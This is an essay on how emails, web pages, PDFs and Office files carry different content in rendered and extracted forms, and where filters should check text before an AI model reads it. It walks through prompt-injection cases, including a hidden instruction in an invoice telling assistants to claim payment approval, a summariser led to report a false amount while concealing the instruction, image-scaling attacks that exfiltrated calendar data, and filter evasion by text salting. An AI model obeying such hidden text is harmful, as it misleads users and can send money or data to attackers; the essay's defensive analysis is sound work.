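# Which version of an email, web page or document to check before an AI system reads it

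## How one item comes to say several things

An email, a web page or a PDF usually carries its content in more than one form. A newsletter email contains both a plain-text version and an HTML version. A web page exists as source code and as the page a browser draws from that code. A PDF holds instructions for drawing letters and separate data for turning those letters back into searchable text. Each form is a *representation* of the item. People normally see only the *rendered view*, which is the item as software draws it on a screen. An AI model more often gets *extracted text*, which a program recovers from the item without drawing it.

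The representations of an item usually agree. When two of them differ in meaning, by accident or by design, the difference is a *mismatch*. Mismatches become a security problem because organisations put *filters* in front of their staff and their AI systems. A filter is any component that inspects content and decides whether to pass, change, hold or block it. It has to inspect some representation of the item, and the one it treats as the real content is its *authoritative representation*. If that is the wrong one, the filter can approve a harmless text while the person or model behind it reads something else.

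### Email

MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions), the standard that gave email its attachments and formatting, lets a sender include several versions of the same content in one email under the label "multipart/alternative". *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part Two* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996), better known as RFC 2046, sets the rule for choosing among them. The sender puts the plainest version first and the richest last, and the receiving program should display the last version it can. If a plain-text part is followed by an HTML part, a program that can display HTML shows the HTML, and any other program shows the plain text. Freed and Borenstein concede that a programmer might find the opposite order more sensible, but they chose this one because older mail programs would show the whole message raw, and this order puts the readable version at the top.

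The scheme depends on the sender's honesty. Freed and Borenstein describe the parts as interchangeable versions of the same information. They allow for some loss between versions, but their rule doesn't require the receiving program to compare them. They also thought it most important that a program not automatically show the user several versions of the same data. This keeps the inbox tidy, but someone reading the HTML part sees nothing to suggest that the plain part differs.

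Senders also put the parts in the wrong order. A user complained to Mozilla about an airline's booking confirmation that had the HTML part first and the plain text part last. The user acknowledged that Thunderbird, Mozilla's mail program, was strictly following RFC 2046, but asked for more flexibility. A program with that flexibility would show a different part of the message from one that strictly followed the standard, so what the recipient sees depends on their software.

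Software that passes mail to an AI model chooses which version of a message the model reads. Microsoft's Graph interface lets an application fetch a message body as HTML, the default, or as text, and also offers the full MIME source. Debian's sample Python script *email-read-alternative.py* prints a short preview from the simplest part of a message, then displays the richest part if the user asks for the full message. A sender who wrote different things in the two parts could make the preview differ from the full message.

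### Web pages

A browser processes a page in several steps before showing it, and each step can change which text is present. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* describes these steps in Chrome. The browser first parses the HTML source into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements and their text. It never rejects bad markup but repairs it silently. Scripts can then rewrite the tree, so the finished DOM may contain sentences that are not in the source. Next, the browser works out styles and positions. It leaves elements that the style sheet switches off out of the layout, and a style rule can add visible text that is not in the DOM. The browser then paints the page. Grigorik's *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (2014) also describes how the browser keeps only the parts it needs for drawing. Those parts can still include text that no visitor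 can read, such as white letters on a white background.

The browser also uses the DOM to build an accessibility tree for screen readers and similar aids. According to *Accessibility tree*, a page in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, each entry can record an element's name, description, role and state, such as that it is a button or a ticked checkbox. This tree also doesn't exactly match the screen. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, includes a heading that a dedicated attribute removes from the tree but leaves visible on the screen.

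"The text of the page" is therefore ambiguous. MDN's *Node* warns developers about two browser properties with similar names. textContent returns the text of every element, including hidden elements and scripts, while innerText takes styling into account and leaves out hidden elements. A page can reach a model in even more forms. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested four common ones: text stripped of its tags, HTML with its markup and comments, the raw server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot from a browser that has drawn the page.

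In February 2026 Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, introduced a feature that can convert a page on request and send AI agents Markdown, a light text format, while people's browsers get the HTML. The fe​ature is meant to reduce cost, because providers bill by the token, the small unit of text that models read. Cloudflare's announcement, *Markdown for Agents*, took up 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown.

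### PDFs and Office files

The PDF format separates drawing from text recovery by design. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, trace both processes through the PDF standard, ISO 32000. To draw a page, a viewer follows commands that place character codes at given positions, and the font supplies a shape for each code. To recover text, an extractor converts the same codes to Unicode, the standard numbering of letters and symbols. It first looks for a translation table in the font. If there is none, it infers the characters from the names of the font's letter shapes. If that fails, it treats each code as a Unicode number.

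Text extraction from a PDF doesn't use the shapes drawn on the page. A font can display one letter and give the extractor another, and extractors differ in how they fill gaps in the font's character mapping. The format also lets an author attach replacement text to part of a page, which some extractors return instead of the visible letters. These features are useful, mainly for search, copying and accessibility. But the standard never required the displayed and extracted text to match, and it predates the use of language models to read PDFs.

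An extractor can also return text in the wrong order. Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services and found at least one exploitable gap in each. They describe a grid that a person reads across as A, B, C, D, E, F, but that the file stores column by column. An extractor that follows the file returns A, C, E, B, D, F, which keeps every word but scrambles the relations between them.

Office documents can also display something different from what they store. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that stores a budget of 1,000,000 and uses an ordinary Excel format to show figures in thousands. A manager who opens the file sees $1,000, but widely used extractors ignore the format and pass 1,000,000 to the model. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, even though the file contains no hidden text or instructions.

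Li divides extraction into three decisions, and the same division works for other formats. *Selection* is the choice of what to include, *interpretation* is the choice of whether to apply display rules, and *serialisation* is the choice of what order to put content in when the page arranges it in two dimensions. The budget went wrong at interpretation and the grid at serialisation. *Hidden text*, which is present in the source or the extracted text but absent from the rendered view, gets through at selection. It is the most familiar kind of mismatch, but a defence that looks only for hidden text will miss mismatches that arise from interpretation and serialisation.

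### From the inbox to the model

When someone emails an assistant that helps a company pay its bills, a server receives the message as one long run of bytes. A *parser*, a program that reads a format and works out its structure and content, splits the bytes into headers, body parts and attachments. A converter then prepares one or more of the parts for a model by stripping the tags from the HTML, rewriting it as Markdown, or rendering it as an image. Documents are usually converted to text because it costs less. Li puts the cost of text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document as images and having a model read them. Next, a filter inspects the result. If the result passes, the application combines it with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and the finished text or image is the *model input*. The model then answers a question about the email or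 acts on it, for example by filing the invoice or scheduling the payment.

A company's mail gateway filters a message before the assistant's software fetches it, and the gateway has its own parser. Two parsers may recover different content from the same bytes, which is called *parser disagreement*. Conversion can add further differences, so filters early and late in the chain may check different texts for the same email.

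*Prompt injection* also works through the model input. An attacker places instructions in content so that an AI model reading it follows them. Khodayari and colleagues explain that this is possible because many applications put the developer's instructions and a stranger's text into one natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. An attacker who can get a sentence into the model input may be able to change what the assistant does, even if the sentence doesn't appear in the rendered view.

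Many prompt injections on web pages are invisible to human visitors. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, and collected about 3,300 more from two other sources. About 87% of the combined collection was hidden from visitors. The search count is a lower bound because searching for known phrases misses new wording and other languages.

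### An invoice with two bank accounts

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a regular supplier, emails an invoice to a company. The plain-text part gives the supplier's real bank account, ending in 4417, but the HTML part gives the fraudster's, ending in 9062. The HTML also contains a request, hidden from people by its styling, for any AI assistant to report that the finance department has already approved the payment. Four readers of this message will get different information from it.

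| Reader | What it works from | Bank account | Hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail client that displays HTML | HTML part, drawn on screen | 9062 | Not visible |
| Filter that reads only plain text | Plain-text part | 4417 | Absent |
| Assistant given the plain part | Plain-text part | 4417 | Absent |
| Assistant given text stripped from the HTML | All text in the HTML part | 9062 | Present, and looks like any other line |

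A filter that compares the account in the plain part with the company's supplier records finds a match and passes the message. The clerk then sees the fraudster's account. If the clerk asks an assistant to double-check, it will report 4417 or 9062, depending on which part of the email its developer chose to have it read. If it reports 9062, it may add that finance has approved the payment. The table is for an extractor that ignores styling. One that applies styling would drop the approval sentence if the style sheet stops it from being displayed, but probably not if the sentence is only white on white. A clerk with a text-only mail program would see 4417, the account the filter checked.

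The hidden sentence, at least, closely resembles one used in a real campaign. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes messages that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. They impersonated a cybersecurity company, carried invoices for around $88,000 and typically went to financial controllers. A human reader saw ordinary invoice fraud, but the HTML also contained an invisible instruction for AI agents that summarise or act on email.

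### Three separate failures

The invoice runs together three failures that can each occur alone and that call for different repairs.

An item can say different things to a person and a model when it contains text that the person cannot see. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) reports a demonstration in which hidden text in an email caused Google's Gemini to add a false security warning to its summary. The recipient saw nothing odd in the email and would have taken the warning for Google's own. By October 2026, the technique had reached real phishing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found messages built to manipulate both AI assistants and the people who use them.

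The hidden text does not have to be hostile or even look like a command. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF algebra quiz with a sixth problem that appeared in the extracted text but not on the printed page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. One quiz and two assistants are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that a model can notice a mismatch and still let it change the task.

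A different failure happens when text that the recipient never sees sways the filter. If a filter scores everything in the HTML part for signs of fraud, a sender can lower an invoice's score by adding hidden paragraphs of dull business prose, without changing the visible invoice. Hidden text can also cause the opposite error, as when a leftover passage gets an innocent newsletter blocked. If the filter is itself a language model, the hidden passage can be a prompt injection aimed at the filter. The oldest precedent is in web search, where site owners were using white-on-white text a quarter of a century ago to influence search engines, as Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. Search ranking programs were open to the same trick as security filters because they also weighed words that no visitor would read.

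The filter can also miss content that the reader's software recovers. The plain-text filter in the invoice example misses account 9062 because its designers pointed it at the wrong part of the message, but a filter that tries to read the whole message can also miss content if it parses the message differently from the reader's software. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) describes this problem for attachments. Mail products differ in how they resolve conflicting headers, find the boundaries between parts and decode damaged data, so a gateway may find no attachment in a malformed message while the recipient's mail program offers one for download. Chen's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet engineers, and it expired in September 2026 without becoming a standard.

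### Coverage, soundness and completeness

That goal is *coverage*: everything the reader gets was in what the filter checked. Write $D$ for the item, $F(D)$ for the content the filter checked, and $R_r(D)$ for the content that a reader's software $r$ recovers. Coverage requires

$$R_r(D) \subseteq F(D) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in use.}$$

Chen applies the condition to attachments and to every supported mail program that might plausibly expose them. The condition also applies to text, with an AI assistant as one more $r$. Chen calls the property "coverage equivalence", which is slightly misleading because the filter must check everything that any reader gets but may also check more. For text, the members of these sets must be whole readings with their words in order, not individual words. A filter that checks A, C, E, B, D, F has covered every word in the grid but has not checked the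 sentence that a person reads across it.

Coverage compares the filter with the reader and leaves open whether the reader got a faithful account of the page. For that, Liu and Ming define two further properties. Let $V(D)$ be the set of claims a person can see in the document, and $X_e(D)$ the set of claims in the text that extractor $e$ produces. *Soundness* means that $X_e(D)$ contains no material claim that is absent from $V(D)$ or contradicts it. *Completeness* means that $X_e(D)$ leaves out nothing in $V(D)$ whose absence would change the outcome of the task. Liu and Ming give the definitions in words. With $T$ for the claims that are material to the task, they come to

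$$X_e(D) \cap T \subseteq V(D) \quad \text{(soundness)}, \qquad V(D) \cap T \subseteq X_e(D) \quad \text{(completeness)}.$$

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. Both properties therefore depend on the task. An extractor that loses the small print is complete for someone asking which account to pay, but may be incomplete for someone asking about late fees. Both properties also depend on the viewing software. Li, who works with a similar pair of human view and extracted text, names the application used for the human view, because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently.

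Liu and Ming apply the same two tests to the model's output, written $M_n(D,q)$ for a task prompt $q$, in place of $X_e(D)$. The results can differ from those for $X_e(D)$. For example, if an assistant receives the hidden sentence but ignores it, the extraction was unsound but the answer may still be sound.

The invoice shows that coverage and faithfulness are independent. Let $V(D)$ be what the clerk sees in HTML, with account 9062. The assistant given the plain part reads exactly what the filter checked, so coverage holds. But its text is unsound because it has account 4417, which contradicts the screen, and incomplete because it lacks 9062. The assistant given the stripped HTML has a complete text because it includes 9062, but the hidden sentence makes that text unsound. Coverage also fails for this assistant because the filter checked neither account 9062 nor the hidden sentence.

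The three conditions don't prevent unseen text from swaying the filter. Suppose the assistant receives exactly the visible words of the HTML part, while the filter checks the whole message. Coverage, soundness and completeness all hold, but a hidden paragraph can still change the filter's verdict because $F(D)$ includes text outside $V(D)$. Enlarging $F(D)$ is the obvious way to secure coverage, but each enlargement gives senders another place to put words that only the filter checks.

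## First position: check exactly what the model will read

A language model can respond only to the text or image that an application gives it. Other text in an email's HTML, or different content on the recipient's screen, doesn't affect the answer unless it becomes part of that input. On this view, the filter should run after the last conversion and check exactly the text or image that the model will receive.

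Write $R_m(D)$ for the content that the model receives. Coverage required the filter's content $F(D)$ to include it. This placement makes the two equal:

$$F(D) = R_m(D).$$

A filter that checks exactly what the model will read covers all of the model's input in every format, including formats that the filter's designer has never heard of. A sender also can't lower an invoice's fraud score by padding it with paragraphs that the model never receives, because the filter doesn't receive them either.

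A designer who checks the model input also doesn't need a catalogue of hiding tricks. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDFs, attackers need only place instructions in a representation "that the system consumes and the human user does not inspect". A format may have dozens of places to put such text, but anything that reaches the model from them is in the model input.

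Some harmful content doesn't exist until the text is extracted. Li describes a Word report in which a reader sees "authorized", but a hidden fragment just before it contains the letters "un". An extractor that keeps hidden text and joins neighbouring fragments gives the model "unauthorized". A filter that checked the stored fragments separately would find nothing wrong with either.

### Insertion and evasion

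The argument is older than language models. A network intrusion detection system watches copies of passing traffic for signs of an attack. Data cross a network in small packets, which the system and the receiving machine must each put back together. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that the system fails whenever its reconstruction differs from the receiving machine's.

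They described two ways this can happen. In *insertion*, the monitor accepts a packet that the target machine rejects, so the monitor's copy contains extra data. In *evasion*, the monitor rejects a packet that the target accepts, so its copy is missing data. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at the word ATTACK, and a sender transmits one letter per packet.

| | Letters sent | Monitor's copy | Target's copy |
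|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A, T, T, X, A, C, K | ATTXACK | ATTACK |
| Evasion | A, T, T, A, C, K | ATTCK | ATTACK |

In the first row, the packet with the X might have a bad checksum, a number machines use to detect damaged data. The target discards the packet, but a monitor that never verifies checksums keeps it. In the second row, the monitor wrongly discards the second A. The alarm does not go off in either case. Coverage fails even in the insertion case, where the monitor has every letter that the target has, because the extra X splits the word in the monitor's copy.

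Making the monitor generally stricter or more lenient doesn't solve the problem, because Ptacek and Newsham found that strictness allows evasion and leniency allows insertion. The monitor has to be exactly as strict as the machine it protects, and the packets alone may not show how strict that is. For example, two fragments can carry different data for the same position in a message. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, kept the newer data in some cases. A packet can also pass the monitor and expire before it reaches that machine.

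Ptacek and Newsham tried these ideas on four commercial products, using a well-known attack on web servers that all four normally detected. None detected it once the packets carrying it arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product they examined.

### Imitating the receiving machine

A monitor can resolve many of these ambiguities if it is configured for the target's operating system. Two widely used monitors, Suricata and Snort, later adopted this approach. An administrator assigns each machine on the network a set of reassembly rules, and the monitor uses them to reconstruct that machine's traffic as the machine itself is expected to.

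A monitor that imitates other systems has to be updated as they change. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) compared three monitors with current operating systems on all nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap. Two of the monitors, Suricata and Snort, used rules from experiments published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux had since changed how they treat overlapping fragments under IPv4, the older of the two internet addressing protocols. The study paired three protocols with four families of operating system. Suricata handled at least one kind of overlap differently from the real system in nine of the 12 pairings, and Snort did in six.

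Suricata and Snort, which imitate each machine's behavior, still matched the real systems more often than Zeek, the third monitor, which applies the same rules to every machine. In 36 test cases under IPv6, the newer addressing protocol, Zeek disagreed with the real systems in 28, Suricata in nine and Snort in six.

A monitor that passes simple tests may fail harder ones. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) reports that, in one set of tests, Suricata and Snort handled every pair of overlapping segments the same way as recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. With three overlapping segments, Suricata differed from all three systems in some cases, while Snort still matched Windows but sometimes differed from Debian and OpenBSD.

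An AI application can avoid this guesswork because the code that calls the language model already holds the finished text and can pass that exact string to a filter first. The network monitor had to imitate the target because it was a separate machine that received only copies of the traffic. A filter that runs its own copy of the extractor, or downloads the web page a second time, is also imitating, and a new library version or a changed setting can make its text differ from what the model reads. If an agent chooses its own tools for opening files, the filter has to check every result before the model receives it. A mail gateway outside the application may have no access to the finished text, and Li notes that chat assistants don't document their extraction steps.

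### What extraction lets through

A small experiment by an independent developer shows why the filter should check an extractor's actual output. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Extraction removed two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's alternative text. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text. Styling hid three of those from human visitors, and the fourth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

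A filter that checked the page's HTML source would have had to process six instructions, including two that could not affect this system. A filter that checked the page as displayed would have had to process one. The extracted text contained the four instructions that could affect the system, and only those four.

Those four are specific to Saxton's extractors, and another system could let through a different set. Li found that markitdown, a popular converter, does pass on alternative text from PowerPoint slides. A team using markitdown would therefore be wrong about slides if it relied on a list of safe hiding places based on Saxton's setup. A filter that checks the text the model will read doesn't need such a list.

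Saxton's assistants followed none of the four instructions. When asked about the bins by three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands and send email, they gave the correct prices and collection days and reported the instructions as untrusted text. Saxton still doesn't rely on the model's judgement, because the next page will have different wording. Once any part of the system has read a web page, a separate program stops it from writing files, sending messages or running commands.

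An email summariser did much worse in a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Microsoft Outlook add-in that sent each message's headers and HTML body to a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a simple request for a summary. Outlook displayed 537 characters of the test message, an invoice email, but the model received 1,009, including 472 characters of hidden text. The hidden text contained instructions to use a different amount and date, and not to mention those instructions.

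Gibney fixed the criteria in advance and ran the clean and the altered message ten times each. All ten summaries of the clean message gave the real deadline, while all ten of the altered one gave the false date and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure, and none of those ten mentioned the hidden notice.

The ten-out-of-ten result slightly overstates the evidence. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the runs were closer to one result repeated than to ten independent trials. The test also used one message, one model and no safeguards, and it didn't separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of the instruction. But it does show that a filter would have needed to check all 1,009 characters to have any chance of finding the instruction, which was not among the 537 displayed.

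Attackers use the same approach outside the laboratory. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails before the company found the phishing campaign of October 2026. Mascellino reports that the sample from that campaign looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender's reputation. The email offered the human reader a password-protected attachment. If the reader ignored the attachment, the hidden instructions could still lead an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The company did not estimate how common these attacks are.

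Checking exactly what the model will read has a limit, because a filter and a model can interpret the same characters differently. Two of the hiding methods that Barracuda lists show this. Base64 writes data as a run of letters and digits, which a capable model can often decode but which looks like gibberish to a filter that searches for suspicious phrases. Zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen, can break up a phrase so that an exact search misses it. Using a capable language model as the filter narrows this gap, but the filter is then open to prompt injection too.

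Barracuda and Gibney recommend removing hidden material before the model reads a message. This is compatible with checking the model input if the filter checks what is left after the removal.

### Images that change when resized

The case for checking last is even stronger with images. AI systems often shrink large pictures before a model processes them, and software calculates each pixel of the smaller picture from several pixels of the original, with some counting more than others. An attacker can exploit this to make a picture that looks harmless at full size but contains readable instructions once the system has shrunk it. A careful person or a good filter could study the full-size picture and find no instructions.

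Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated the technique on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. In Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, an uploaded picture caused the tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The tool showed no preview and was configured to approve actions in connected services without asking the user. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's interface for developers, the screen showed the full-size image while the model received a scaled-down copy.

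Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system does transform an image, Trail of Bits says it should always show the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools. This lets people, as well as filters, check exactly what the model will read. The same preview would help with text, since the recipient of Gibney's altered invoice would have seen the 472 extra characters. It would help little with a long document that nobody will read twice, and not at all with an agent that works unattended. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be ensuring that text in an image can never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

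The last conversion of an image may also happen later than a developer expects. An application can resize a picture, check it and send it to a provider whose own software resizes it again. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that operates websites from screenshots. The agent avoids this problem by sending images at 1440 by 810 pixels, which is small enough that the provider's interface doesn't resize them, so a filter that checks an image at that size checks the version the model receives.

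### Flattened text no longer shows what was hidden

The main objection to this position is that the model input may contain the harmful words but not the evidence that they were hidden. Most text extractors discard styling along with the tags, so a filter at the end of the chain cannot detect that a particular sentence was invisible to the recipient.

This matters much more when the hidden text is an ordinary claim than when it is an obvious command. An order to email configuration files looks out of place on a page about bins, whether or not a visitor can see it. In one of Li's experiments, a compliance report contained hidden statements, such as a false claim that a vendor held a security certification. In October 2026, Li gave the report to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. In 52 of the 80 trials, the answer repeated the false claim without noting any discrepancy.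 The results ranged from none in ten for ChatGPT to ten in ten for Gemini.

Li explains that the model "has no basis for distinguishing it from the visible content". A filter that receives only the extracted text has the same problem. For example, a filter can find the word "unauthorized" from the earlier example only by checking the extracted text, where it is a normal dictionary word in a normal sentence.

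### Labels that travel with the text

The developer can answer this objection by keeping a record of visibility when the styling goes. The extractor would then produce a series of pairs,

$$(t_1, v_1), (t_2, v_2), \ldots, (t_n, v_n),$$

where $t_i$ is a passage of text and $v_i$ records whether a person could see it in the rendered view. The model receives the passages $t_1$ to $t_n$. The filter receives the same passages and the labels as well, so it still checks everything the model will read, but it also knows which sentences were hidden.

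Software can compute such labels. Khodayari and colleagues classified injections on web pages by checking whether the text was hidden by the browser, nearly zero in size, low in contrast with the background, or covered by other elements. They automatically counted HTML comments and server headers as non-visible because browsers never draw them. Li labelled locations in Office files using the format's display rules. Both studies used their labels to measure the problem, so their results don't show how much the labels would help a filter.

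The labels can be wrong. Khodayari and colleagues counted text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 as non-visible, but many people can read pale grey print below that threshold. Li labelled speaker notes invisible because a slide show omits them, although a presenter who opens the notes can read them. A useful label therefore has to specify which view it refers to and apply to a small enough piece of text. One label for the whole paragraph would not show that two letters in "unauthorized" are hidden.

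A label also cannot depend on a short list of hiding methods. *PhantomLint* (2025), which proposes a detector for hidden prompts, describes several methods, including text that matches its background, tiny text and clipping, and argues that detection must work whatever the method. Comparing the extracted text with the page as drawn meets that requirement better than searching the markup for known tricks, though it takes more work.

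*WebFovea* contains a working example of a related kind of label. Some websites protect their numbers with a custom font that displays a digit where the underlying text contains an unrelated character. The agent's text-reading tool replaces each such character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. The developers couldn't just discard every affected passage. On one site, the unreliable characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

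Developers also have to decide where to put the labels. If the application writes them into the model's text, a sender can put fake labels in the body of an email, and the model may not be able to distinguish them from the real ones. Keeping the labels in a separate data field that only the filter reads avoids this, but the model then gets no warning and depends on the filter to act.

Visibility labels don't help with some of the mismatches that involve no hidden text. The spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 and displays $1,000 would be correctly labeled "visible", but the label wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The extractor would have to record the displayed value too. Missing text is even harder to catch, because a passage that the extractor dropped gets no label. Li gives the example of a manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that reads only the main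 body omits the limit, and nothing in the remaining text shows that it is missing.

### The invoice

If the assistant at the company that received the fraudulent invoice reads text extracted from the HTML, the filter now receives the fraudster's account, 9062, and the hidden request to report that finance has approved the payment. The filter can compare the account with the supplier records, find no match and hold the message, which a filter checking the plain-text part let through. It may also recognise the request as prompt injection, because the request addresses AI assistants. If the fraudster rewrites the request as a bare statement that finance has approved the payment, the wording alone gives the filter little reason to object, but a label recording that the recipient couldn't see the statement would give it one.

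Now suppose the assistant reads the plain-text part. The filter receives the supplier's real account, 4417, and passes the message. That verdict is correct for the text the model reads, and an assistant that schedules the payment itself will send the money to the real supplier. But a clerk who pays the account shown on screen will still pay the fraudster, perhaps after the assistant has truthfully reported that the email gives the supplier's usual account.

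## Second position: treat what a person would see as the content

The clerk pays account 9062 because that is the number on the screen. The plain-text part and the hidden request don't affect the decision. Under the second position, the filter should also judge the email only by its rendered view, and the assistant should not receive any text outside that view.

The argument is that people rely on what they can see in a document. A supplier who sends an invoice expects the customer to act on the page as it appears, and the customer expects the supplier to stand by it. Nobody can dispute a sentence they don't know is there. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge whom Techdirt quotes, applied this to courts, where each side must be able to answer what the other tells the judge. That breaks down if one side can "deliver guidance to the court's tool that the judge never sees". In August 2026 Techdirt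 reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings and hid more after being caught.

If $V(D)$ stands, a little loosely, for all the content a person can see, the position comes to

$$F(D) = V(D) \quad \text{and} \quad R_m(D) = V(D).$$

When both equations hold, the filter checks everything the model reads, hidden padding can't change the filter's verdict, and the assistant and the clerk work from the same invoice. Checking only the model input doesn't guarantee the last of these. In this example, the filter would again catch account 9062, and the false statement that finance had approved the payment would never reach the assistant.

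### Search engines and zero-size fonts

Search engines had to deal with hidden text long before AI assistants did. Google (2007) was already telling site owners to avoid hidden text and links. Google's current policy covers content that someone places on a page "solely to manipulate search engines" and that visitors can't easily view. Its examples include white text on a white background and text behind an image. The policy allows tabs, slideshows and similar elements that show and hide content to help visitors.

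Google also reduces what a site owner can gain from hidden text. *Google Discounts Hidden Text For Search Rankings But* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2018) quotes Google's John Mueller as saying "we discount hidden text for ranking". Mueller added that a search for the exact words in quotation marks could still find the page, so Google kept the hidden text in its index. A mail filter could similarly keep the whole message for investigators but base its verdict on the visible part.

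Spammers use hidden text to dilute suspicious words. Suppose a simple filter scores an email by the share of its words that are suspicious. If $k$ of the $n$ visible words are suspicious and the sender adds $h$ harmless hidden words, the score falls from

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{k}{n+h}.$$

If a filter scores an email by its share of suspicious words, an email with six among 60 scores 10%. Adding 540 hidden words cuts the score to 1%, although the recipient sees the same message. A filter that counts only visible words still gives 10%. The sender could make the padding visible, but 540 words about something else would make the message less convincing to the recipient.

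Senders also use zero-size fonts to break up words. A few invisible letters in the middle of "password" will defeat a filter that searches the source for that word, while the reader sees it whole. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes both tricks, which the industry calls text salting. Between April and mid-July 2026, Barracuda detected more than a million phishing attacks that used salting in a campaign offering rewards and gift cards. That figure covers detected attacks, so it doesn't show how often salting got an email past a filter. The hidden passages were stories and project notes, full of words like "puppy" and "book". Barracuda says security tools must analyse what users see as well as the source code.

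### Newsletters and novels inside phishing emails

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described two phishing emails that seemed designed to sway AI filters. One posed as a cloud storage renewal notice and contained hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter. The sender apparently hoped that text spam filters had already accepted would make the scam look like ordinary marketing. The other posed as a health insurance announcement. It contained, in almost the same colour as the background, a passage from a romance novel in which three characters calmly discuss the wording of a guide.

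Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but neither passage contains an instruction for the model. Both are closer to the padding that spammers used against older filters. Sublime's filter caught both emails. It caught the first using signals such as suspicious links, urgent language and a sender who had never written before.

Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but could imagine a situation where it would. Wescott had seen a few dozen cases in the week of the interview. Sublime's experience is limited evidence that the tactic fails, because a security company knows most about the emails its own filter catches. Sublime's filter also weighs many signals besides the text, and a filter that relied on a language model's reading of the HTML would probably be easier to fool.

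*Too salty to handle*, a study by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, provides some evidence for this. The group gave the full HTML of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A short hidden addition changed the model's assessment from neutral to positive. Another changed the email's apparent purpose from requesting an action to scheduling a meeting. These are two examples from one email and one old model, and a complete filter might still have blocked the message. In a separate English phishing email, hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection.

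Talos monitored the use of hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025. It then searched about a month of emails for common styling that can hide content, and found it much more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate mail. The sample was unusual because it contained only emails that customers had reclassified. The search also picked up hidden tracking images and alternative page layouts. Talos recommends removing or ignoring invisible text before the detection software runs. That advice doesn't depend on the exact proportions, since a filter can ignore hidden text without treating it as proof of an attack.

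### Reading the drawn page

Removing hidden text doesn't help when all the text is visible but the extractor recovers different words. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, showed what someone could do with fonts that display one letter and give software another. They tried the idea on three kinds of service that extracted text from PDFs:

- **Reviewer assignment.** They rebuilt the system that INFOCOM, an academic conference, used to match papers with reviewers, using 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers. By changing the key words that the software extracted, an author could steer a submission to a chosen reviewer.
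- **Plagiarism detection.** They altered ten published papers to get similarity scores of 5% to 15% from Turnitin, a plagiarism checker. Scores that low look natural for honest work.
- **Web search.** They submitted five altered papers to four search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the papers under words that a visitor would not see on the page. Google indexed them too, but the attack failed there.

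Optical character recognition (OCR) software offers a defence because it recognises text in an image from the shapes that a person sees. Markwood and colleagues considered running OCR on whole documents but objected that it was slow and raised too many false alarms. They estimated that it would have to process 50,000 to 75,000 characters per document. Their own method checks 100 to 2,000 characters, because it draws each character used in each embedded font once, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the character's code. They also needed a list of lookalikes, because OCR can mistake the Icelandic letter þ for a p.

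This check takes less computation than reading the whole drawn page, but it catches only fonts that draw a different letter from the one the code specifies. White text in an ordinary font passes because every letter matches its code, and so does text stored in the wrong order. Reading the whole drawn page leaves out the white text and at least gives the software the positions it needs to restore the order.

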